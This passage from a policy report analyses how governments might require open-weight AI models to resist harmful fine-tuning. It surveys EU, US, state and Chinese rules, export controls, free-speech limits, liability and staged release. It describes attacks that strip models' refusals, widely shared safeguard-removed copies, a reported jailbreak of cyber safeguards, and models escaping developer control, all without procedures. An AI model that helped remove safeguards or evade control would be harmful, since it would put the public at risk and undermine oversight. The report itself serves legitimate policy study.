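California's next attempt, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), relies mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

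These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, choose safeguards and use outside evaluators. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. SB 53 counts a developer's own fine-tuning towards the compute threshold but doesn't require the developer to test what happens when someone else fine-tunes the model.

The law can still make a voluntary promise binding. If a company writes in its framework that it will run worst-case fine-tuning tests before publishing weights, failing to run them violates the law, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

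SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised modification of a model's weights if it leads to death or injury. This applies more clearly to stolen weights than to open ones, because most open licences authorise modification. The law's broader category of harm from catastrophic risks could still cover a catastrophe caused by an altered open-weight model, but developers would report it only after it happened.

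New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stronger. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, and would have barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. These provisions would have come close to requiring worst-case fine-tuning tests for open-weight models.

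Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither it nor Illinois's audit law sets a standard for resistance to fine-tuning.

### Federal guidance and proposals

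The most relevant federal document is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The guidance recommends that developers estimate how someone could misuse a model, measure that risk, and decide before release whether their safeguards are adequate. It describes fine-tuning as one way to get around safeguards and notes that a developer has few ways to limit a model once its weights are widely available.

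The second draft of NIST's guidance put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This suits open-weight developers better, but it has the same weakness as the comparisons in OpenAI's gpt-oss test, because successive models can each add a little risk and together add a lot. The guidance would remain voluntary even if NIST finalised it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in September 2025, would go further by creating a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part before deploying them. The tests could include fine-tuning attacks, but developers would have to make their models resist those attacks only if the government set a pass mark and could stop the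 release of a model that failed.

Federal policy has otherwise favoured open weights. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them at that time. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release such models. The two main federal steps of 2026, the June order and the September accord described earlier, set no standard for resistance to fine-tuning.

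### Chinese rules

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers must prevent illegal content, use lawfully obtained training data and act against users who break the law. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

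The measures exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They mention "optimisation training", which includes fine-tuning, but only to require that the data be lawful. If a Chinese company fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model and runs a public chatbot on it, the company is responsible for what the chatbot produces. The measures do not require the original developer to make the weights hard to alter, and they offer little protection against someone who uses an altered copy privately or abroad.

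The accompanying tests have the same focus. Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it is not supposed to answer. A model can pass a test like this and still stop refusing such questions after light fine-tuning. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025, but it is only recommended and does not by itself bind companies.

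The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework* deals more directly with altered models. The first version, from September 2024, warns that flaws in a foundation model can pass to the models that others fine-tune from it. The September 2025 revision also discusses risks from open-source models. Both versions are guidance, and neither sets a test that developers must pass before publishing weights.

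### The rules compared

| Instrument | Main duty | Is fine-tuning named? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Binding; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Use and test "sufficiently robust" safeguards; report to the AI Office | Yes, as an attack | Voluntary way to comply with the Act |
| EU guidelines on modifiers | Take on provider duties above one-third of the original compute | Yes, as a kind of modification | Not binding |
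| California SB 1047 | Take reasonable care that models and derivatives don't cause critical harm | Yes, with compute and cost limits | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Only in counting compute | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Not as an attack to withstand | Binding from January 2027 |
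| NIST AI 800-1 | Manage misuse risk before release | Yes, as a way around safeguards | Voluntary |
| China's Interim Measures | Control content and data in public AI services | Only in rules on training data | Binding since August 2023 |
| China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* | Consider risks that pass to altered models | Yes, as a way for flaws to spread | Guidance |

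## How could a requirement be enforced once weights are public?

A regulator would have to enforce the requirement mostly before release, because it can't delete the copies people already have. After release, it can still fine the developer, order websites to remove the model and stop companies from building on it. These steps make a dangerous model harder to find and run, and less profitable to publish, but they don't make it more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

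### Why punishment comes too late

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it the way a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes. The developer has no list of who holds copies, and the people who most want a model with weak safeguards are the least likely to install a better version.

Copies also spread faster than an authority can react. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, downloading the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro's compressed weights takes

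$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{10^{9} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 11{,}200 \text{ seconds}$$

or about three hours. A model with 30 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes eight minutes. Even a court order obtained within a day would come after the first copies.

The threat of punishment could still make developers careful, but it has less effect when the damage could exceed what they can pay. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, for an expected damage of $10 million. A developer worth $500 million can lose at most $500 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. If a test that would prevent the damage costs $2 million, the developer saves money on average by skipping it.

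A fine for publishing without a certificate works better, because the regulator doesn't have to wait for harm or prove who caused it. If the regulator catches nine in ten uncertified releases, any fine above about $1.7 million makes the test the cheaper choice in this example. But the fine is difficult to collect if the developer has no money or business in the country.

### From the developer to the final user

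Only the developer can prevent the release, because it holds every copy before publication and can wait for an audit. After publication, fines, lawsuits and market restrictions affect the developer's finances and its next model. A ban on paid services could hurt a company that gives weights away to attract customers, but not an anonymous group or a university with nothing to sell.

Hosting sites can take a model down, which removes its most convenient source. The International AI Safety Report, a review commissioned by the British government, notes that sites such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to WXXI News. A site can also automatically block a known file by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Users can also move to foreign sites or share files directly. The developer of one program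 that removes models' safeguards told NPR that he was preparing for sites to take altered models down.

Cloud providers matter most for models too large to run at home, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose compressed weights alone would fill 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. This is convincing for companies that run the model and can monitor requests and answers. A company that only rents out machines may know little more than who the customer is and how many chips they use. Neither kind of company can do anything about small models that people run on their own computers. The head of Alice told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough to strip a model's safeguards.

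Regulators can easily reach downstream modifiers that are companies with customers, but would struggle to reach people who upload altered copies under a pseudonym. The EU's compute test leaves out nearly all modifiers of either kind. A stricter rule could ban anyone from distributing a copy that exceeds a stated level of danger, but it would need exceptions. Altered models help some security researchers, and a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre told NPR that police might use them to simulate attacks.

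Ordinary criminal law already covers end users who commit weapons offenses, fraud or hacking, whatever tool they used. Detecting misuse is difficult because an open-weight model can run offline, without the developer or anyone else seeing the requests. Police would normally need some other clue, such as a purchase or a message. WXXI News found mainly anecdotes about how people use altered models, including a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had researched explosives with one.

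### How many altered models are there?

On 31 May 2026, WXXI News reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified with one common method to remove their ability to refuse requests, up from about 600 in 2024. By autumn, CBS News found more than 8,000 under the search term for that method.

A search like this counts uploads that carry the term, not dangerous models. One altered model can appear many times because people upload compressed versions, converted files and reposts. A tiny model that can barely write a paragraph counts as much as a leading one. The search also misses copies under other names, on other sites or on private computers, and models altered by other methods. It doesn't measure downloads or harm.

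The growth shows that altered copies are common and easy to find, and that checking each one would be a lot of work for a hosting site. A regulator would learn more from counting the original models that are dangerous without safeguards and have at least one public altered copy. The founder of Mindgard told CBS News that every open-weight model has an altered version. If he is right, the count would include every open-weight model that is dangerous without safeguards.

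### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Export controls are the main power the US government has used to stop access to an AI model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. According to Lawfare, the department cited a possible jailbreak of the models' cyber safeguards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time and disabled both models for everyone.

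The order treated access to a model as an export. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that customers abroad never received the weights, which normally stay on American servers. The order also covered foreigners in the United States through the idea of a "deemed export", under which giving a foreign national a controlled item counts as sending it abroad. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that neither the export statute nor its regulations establish that access is an export.

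A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. When that article was written, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions. The government never published the order in the Federal Register, its official journal.

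The order worked quickly because Anthropic held the weights and could switch the models off. On 13 June, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that let anyone download and run them. Even if Z.ai had obeyed a similar order, it could not have switched off the copies that others had downloaded.

### Did further controls on weights follow?

In January 2025, the Biden administration created a US export classification for the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that it did not cover widely available weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the formal repeal, which removed the classification, took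 effect on 19 November 2026.

The repeal doesn't necessarily prevent another letter like the one to Anthropic, because that letter reportedly relied on powers over military and intelligence uses. Controlling published weights would be harder still, because US export rules generally exempt software that is already public. An essay in Just Security argues that controls on open models would be easy to evade and could disrupt innovation.

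The November rule controls computing power instead. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it closes a gap that let foreign companies use restricted American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or certain other countries. The rule also covers data centres that start providing such access after receiving the chips.

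BIS measures the amount in units of total processing performance, or TPP, and sets the threshold at 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 reaches about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

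Fine-tuning all the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 560 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the same as an H100. If one Chinese company rented those chips and the data centre had no similar customers, the job would fall below the threshold. An attack on a small model needs one chip for a few minutes. An attacker based in most other countries would not be covered, whatever the size of the job.

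The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. BIS also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill.

### Where export controls could help

Khawam argued in September 2026, before the new rule, that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only at certain chokepoints. Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* summarises his examples as the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models. He also argued that controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles.

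Controls on computing power are poorly suited to stopping harmful fine-tuning, which can cost a few dollars or less. They work better for slowing the development of new leading models, since training one takes enormous numbers of chips. Controls on services that fine-tune models for customers look more useful, because the provider runs the training. But they would mostly affect people who need the service, since someone with the right skills could rent a GPU and fine-tune the model themselves.

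China may have more direct control over its own developers' releases than a foreign regulator would, because it has power over their staff and offices. In July 2026, Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that Chinese officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about limiting transfers of weights abroad. A proposal for new export controls followed in October. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply but has not done so. But China might use its control to protect its industry, and it would have no obvious reason to adopt another country's fine-tuning test.

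### Would a required certificate restrict speech?

In the United States, requiring a certificate before weights are published could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts there are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that require official permission before someone may publish.

Whether weights count as speech is unsettled. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare essay replies that language models are built from expression and represent expressive activity, which gives them a claim to the strongest protection. The digital rights group EFF compares restrictions on AI models to the export controls on encryption software that it challenged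 in the 1990s, a challenge that helped establish that code can be protected speech.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes that lawmakers build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for courts to settle how the First Amendment applies to weights. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, Vagle worries that export control is currently the government's only realistic tool and has few checks. If the government used it to restrict weights and lost in court, it might be unable to regulate releases for some time, and Congress might lose interest in writing a better law. If the government won, it could restrict models with little supervision.

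Older Supreme Court cases show what such protections might look like. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed period. To block a film, a censor had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Court required narrow, objective and definite standards for permits to march.

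For model weights, these cases suggest that the government should publish the danger threshold and attacker budget in advance, and set a deadline after which the developer may publish unless a court orders otherwise. The deadline would have to leave enough time for a real test, which could take weeks for a large model. A judge might also have to examine secret biology questions in a closed hearing. The order against Anthropic was an unpublished letter that took effect immediately, so it had almost none of these protections.

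A certification requirement's chances in court may depend on what the certificate measures. A requirement that a model keep refusing certain questions is close to a rule about what the model may say. A limit on how much a model can help someone make a weapon is easier to defend as a safety rule, though a court could still treat it as a restriction on information. Even requiring developers to publish their audit results could be challenged, because First Amendment scrutiny also applies when the government compels a company to disclose information, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

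### An uncertified model from abroad

Suppose the United States and the EU both require certificates, and a Chinese developer publishes a capable model without one. The release of Kimi K3 gives a realistic timetable. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. That would be enough time for a regulator to ask for a certificate, but less than the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests for most outside tests.

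Other sites have copies within hours of publication. A month later, an American company launches a customer-service product based on the model and sells it in both markets. Some of the powers below already exist, and the new rule would have to create the others.

| Who could act | Against whom | Possible step | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Developer | Demand information, impose a fine, restrict the model's access to the EU market | Strong only if the developer has money or sales in the EU |
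| US Commerce Department | Developer | Restrict its purchases of American technology | May slow its next model |
| Chinese government | Developer | Block the release or punish it afterwards | Strongest before release, but depends on China's willingness to act |
| American or European authorities | Hosting sites under their control | Order removal | Fewer casual downloads; foreign copies remain |
| American or European authorities | Cloud providers under their control | Forbid them to offer the model as a service | Large models become harder to use |
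| American or European authorities | Company selling the product | Stop sales until the model passes an audit | Protects customers; attackers can still use the weights |

The Commerce Department could put the developer on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In July, Uren (2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*) expected the Trump administration to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. Being listed would restrict what the developer can buy, but people could still download its models.

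The American company is the easiest to enforce a requirement against. It has customers, bank accounts and employees within reach of both authorities, and it can hire an auditor because it has the weights. Even without the developer's training code, the auditor could test whether the model becomes dangerous after fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the EU can become the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market. A foreign developer could therefore avoid some duties by excluding the EU in its licence, but those duties would pass to the company that ignored the exclusion.

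Acting against companies that use a model could also put pressure on its developer. Sharma describes the Chinese strategy as giving away the weights and selling products and services around them. If large customers refuse uncertified models, this strategy becomes less profitable and developers have more reason to seek certification. The effect could be considerable, since the National Law Review reports that roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models.

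None of these measures stops a criminal who downloaded the weights on the first day. The regulator can make the uncertified model a bad commercial choice, but only the developer or the developer's government could have prevented the release.

### Who is at fault after an honest audit?

Suppose instead that the developer did everything the regulator asked. It gave an auditor full access, every attack within a $100,000 budget failed, and the model received its certificate. Eight months later, someone discovers a method that removes the safeguards for $50, and a criminal uses it to cause serious harm.

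The case for making the developer pay is that it chose to publish, expected to benefit and could have waited, while the victims had no choice. Earlier defences had done poorly in outside testing, so the developer also had good reason to expect that somebody would eventually find an attack, even though it didn't know which one.

If developers can be penalized for failing to stop an unknown attack, their only sure way to avoid the penalty is to publish nothing. Universities and small companies might stop releasing harmless models because they could not afford the risk. If an audit gave no protection from penalties, developers would also have less reason to pay for a strict one, particularly since its findings could later be used as evidence against them.

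Existing law offers a partial compromise. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear whether a court would call a model defective because a criminal altered it. California's SB 813 is more modest, treating a qualifying audit only as evidence.

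If a model passes its audit but causes harm after release, the developer's liability should depend on why the release seemed safe. Suppose the auditor fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible and found that it still could not give meaningful help with a weapon. If a new method later draws out abilities that nobody had reason to suspect, an honest developer has made a reasonable mistake and should not be punished for it. The case is different if the developer knew the model would be dangerous without its safeguards and relied on one defence to keep them in place. That developer knew how serious a failure would be, and 40 failed attacks could not rule one out. Passing the audit is a good reason not to fine it, but only a weak reason to excuse it from compensating victims.

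Protection should also require the developer to disclose any successful internal attack before the audit, because hiding one makes a pass invalid. Once someone publishes a working attack, the developer should warn users and stop offering the affected version. It cannot retrieve copies already released, but it can be at fault for any it distributes after that.

Auditors should likewise be held responsible if they skip a well-known attack or report a run that never worked properly as evidence of resistance. Making them liable for every attack method discovered later would probably leave few willing to do the work.

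## Should resistance to fine-tuning be mandatory?

Governments have good reason to require developers to test altered copies of their most capable models, but less reason to require that the models resist alteration. Developers don't bear most of the harm from misuse, and those who delay a release for safety put themselves at a competitive disadvantage. But no current defence would meet a demanding standard of resistance, so such a rule would mostly determine which open-weight models developers may publish.

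### Why voluntary safeguards may fall short

A developer earns income from releasing a model, but other people suffer most of the harm if someone misuses it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that companies should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights, which it treats as a separate business decision. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* objects that the decision to publish rests solely on the developer's judgement, with no shared standards. That is an overstatement in the EU, where developers of the most capable models now have legal duties, but it describes most of the world well.

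Competition discourages developers from building defences against harmful fine-tuning. Suppose two developers compete for $100 million in sales, and a useful defence takes two months to build. If both build it or both skip it, they earn $50 million each. If only one builds it, that developer releases late and earns $30 million, while its rival earns $70 million. Whatever the other does, each developer earns $20 million more by skipping the defence. A rule requiring the defence would remove this penalty if it bound both developers, but if it bound only one, that developer would have to accept the loss.

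Some developers have asked for binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI wants independent assessment and mandatory evaluations before deployment. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* comes closer to a mandate on tamper resistance. It proposes testing models before open release to see how well they resist the removal of refusals, and it also proposes obligations for companies that run the models for others.

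Supporters can also argue that a mandate would give developers a financial incentive to build better defences. Casper and colleagues note that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for leading open-weight models. If developers needed a working defence to release a model, the defence would be worth up to all the income from that release. But developers would spend the money on whatever passed the test. If the official test resembled the weakened attack in *TamperBench*, they could pass with Booster and would have no reason to look for anything better.

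Public funding could also pay for the research, without blocking any releases in the meantime. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority.

### A strict standard or a lenient one

If a rule allowed altered copies of a model to score at most 0.5 on the harmfulness scale in *TamperBench*, all 21 models in the benchmark would fail. One of them has only 0.6 billion parameters and could hardly help anyone do serious harm. Regulators could exempt weak models, but the rule would still effectively ban open-weight releases of capable models until somebody built a defence that worked.

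They could instead lower the attacker budget until some models passed. A school or hospital might then read that a model "resists fine-tuning" when an attacker with $4 could remove its safeguards. Such a certificate could be worse than none if it persuaded customers to drop their own checks. A lenient standard would be useful only if it were openly limited to accidental loss of safety.

Either standard could burden honest users, because defences that obstruct harmful training often obstruct ordinary training too. Testing would also be a heavier expense for small companies. A worst-case test with a budget of $1 million would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 20% for one that earns $5 million. Exempting small companies would spare them this expense but leave their models untested.

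Closed developers could also comply more easily, because they keep control of their weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that they stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, says he thinks many of the safety concerns are genuinely held but that commercial considerations are a major factor. The conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone other than closed developers set the thresholds, but it isn't evidence for or against the risk itself.

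### What the industry letter defends

Technology companies set out the benefits of open weights in a letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia organised the letter, according to Masnick (2026), and OpenAI and Google joined a few days after it came out. Microsoft reports that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. They say that competition then lowers costs among model developers and in chips, cloud services and applications, and that customers can keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. These claims are plausible, and several depend on being able to fine-tune the model. A defence that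 made fine-tuning difficult would therefore remove some of the benefits they describe, whereas a test before release would leave the model unchanged.

The security claims are more doubtful. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that, as with open-source software, many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses. Hugging Face's use of open-weight models after it was attacked supports the first argument. The second works less well for safeguards, because an attacker can keep the unrepaired copy.

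The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions", but it doesn't discuss a requirement to resist fine-tuning. It favours protections tied to demonstrated harms. That approach suits a product that its maker can withdraw after the first accident, but published weights can't be withdrawn.

### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in late July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to plan attacks.

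Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing, before release, of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wrote that testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part.

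Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but not with the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop.

He did not propose a required level of resistance to fine-tuning. His tests would still need to include altered copies of open-weight models.

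### Could mandatory testing work as a ban?

Masnick's headline charge was that Anthropic opposes a ban on open models but wants to ban everything that makes them good. Two weeks before Amodei's statement, Lambert (2026) had warned in *6 months to live for open models* that government review could "ban or indefinitely delay" any open-weight model well above GLM-5.2's level. He expected the government to raise its threshold more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed-model companies lobby more effectively.

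The July statement doesn't specify what happens to a model that fails. Amodei was clearer in June, when he wrote that the release of models that do not meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. Nobody can reverse the release of open weights, so only blocking would work for them.

For the most capable open-weight models, the critics are largely right. If an altered copy is dangerous, the developer cannot show a reliable defence, so the model fails certification and its weights stay private. A closed developer with an equally capable model might pass because it can monitor customers. The same rule would therefore affect the two developers differently, which is justified to the extent that the risks differ, as they usually do after release.

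The charge is wrong about weaker models, which would be exempt or would pass without any defence. But more models will cross a fixed danger threshold over time. If a closed model's cyber abilities crossed it today, Barry's estimate suggests that the best open-weight models would do so in six to seven months. From then on, the rule would cap every leading open-weight release unless defences improved enough to justify a higher threshold.

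How close a law comes to a ban also depends on who has to prove what. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge, so release would remain the default and the draft is much narrower than a ban. For open weights, though, the department would need the test results early enough to go to court before publication.

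The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, more closely resembles a licence. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access before release and would generally have to follow its recommendations. The review could last 30 days, with one 30-day extension, and developers could deploy if the government missed the deadline. This addresses Lambert's fear of indefinite delay but not his fear that the government would refuse a release.

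By contrast, the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in August 2026 (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

Lambert and Amodei both recognise that a national rule has a further weakness, because criminals elsewhere can still download a model that remains available in China. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports a related argument from Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser. He expects a new agency to create long queues and handicap the United States against China, which will not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replies that restaurants and carmakers still compete despite safety rules. That answers the claim that regulation destroys competition, but a foreign developer can deliver its weights to American users within hours of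 release, and restaurants face no such competition from abroad.

Chinese restrictions are more plausible than Sacks suggests. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the draft controls China announced in October cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. But an export ban could leave the same models available inside China.

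### What does one more model add?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main test of marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what attackers can already do. An analyst identifies a threat, then examines the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

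Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little research to establish the marginal risk. That does not mean the risk was low. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It also argues that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's safeguards.

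The result can depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline includes closed models, a new open-weight model may seem to add little, even though attackers cannot use the closed ones freely. Lambert objects that closed access is less secure than people assume, and mentions a group that gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos during its limited private test. A fair baseline would therefore count what attackers can get from a closed model before the provider stops them.

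Comparisons with other open-weight models run into the problem raised by the gpt-oss test, that small increases add up. Let Aᵢ be the highest level of dangerous ability available to attackers after release i. The total increase over n releases is

$$(A_1 - A_0) + (A_2 - A_1) + \dots + (A_n - A_{n-1}) = A_n - A_0$$

If a regulator allows each release to add up to two points on a test, ten releases can add 20 points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues gave added harm more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do little after publication. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that other open-weight models performed comparably to gpt-oss on a biology test. This comparison supported releasing gpt-oss, which then became part of the baseline for later models.

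Once several comparable models are public, blocking another one or making it resistant to harmful fine-tuning prevents little harm. The first release at a new level of danger is therefore especially important, because it weakens the case against every later one. A regulator could combine the marginal-risk test with a fixed danger threshold, giving the most scrutiny to the first open-weight model that crosses the threshold and less to later ones.

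### Comparing the alternatives

A simple formula puts the alternatives on the same footing. Let N be the number of people who try to use AI for a serious attack each year, a the share who get the help they need from a model, s the share of those who then get past society's other defences, and D the average damage. The expected harm is

$$H = N \times a \times s \times D$$

Take a hypothetical year with 1,000 attempts, a = 20%, s = 5% and D = $10 million, which gives $100 million in harm. Suppose 30% of attackers use one particular model, and a certified defence halves their success rate. The defence prevents $15 million in harm if none of the thwarted attackers switches to another model, and nothing if they all switch successfully. The certificate reduces only a, and only for the certified model.

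A rule could instead limit how dangerous a model may be after worst-case fine-tuning, which doesn't require a working defence. If a tester can fine-tune a copy past the limit, the developer cannot publish the weights. Weak models pass, and honest users can fine-tune them normally. However, defenders lose open access to some capable models, and the result depends on the tester's skill.

Some Chinese developers have taken steps in this direction. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, while Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. Under a limit of this kind, such reductions would count only if they survived fine-tuning.

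The case for this limit over a certificate of resistance would be stronger if outsiders kept breaking new defences, or if independent teams that fine-tuned the same model reached similar levels of danger. If a dangerous model's defence withstood well-funded public attacks for a year, that would favour the certificate, which would allow a release that the limit would block.

In a **staged release**, a developer offers a model through an API first and publishes the weights later. The developer can still withdraw the model until the weights are out, and defenders have time to prepare. For example, Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the weights of GLM-5.3.

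It is hard to choose the length of the delay. If serious problems come to light at a constant rate, after six months on average, a three-month stage would reveal 39% of them (1 − e^(−3/6)) and a twelve-month stage 86%. But twelve months is about twice the estimated lag of open-weight models behind closed ones in cyber abilities, so somebody else might publish a comparable model first. Ordinary API use also reveals little about how the model behaves once its weights are altered, unless customers can fine-tune it.

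Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests protecting leading AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models passed independent risk evaluations. Staged release would be better than a certificate if past releases showed that most serious problems appeared during the API stage and that defenders used that time to fix them.

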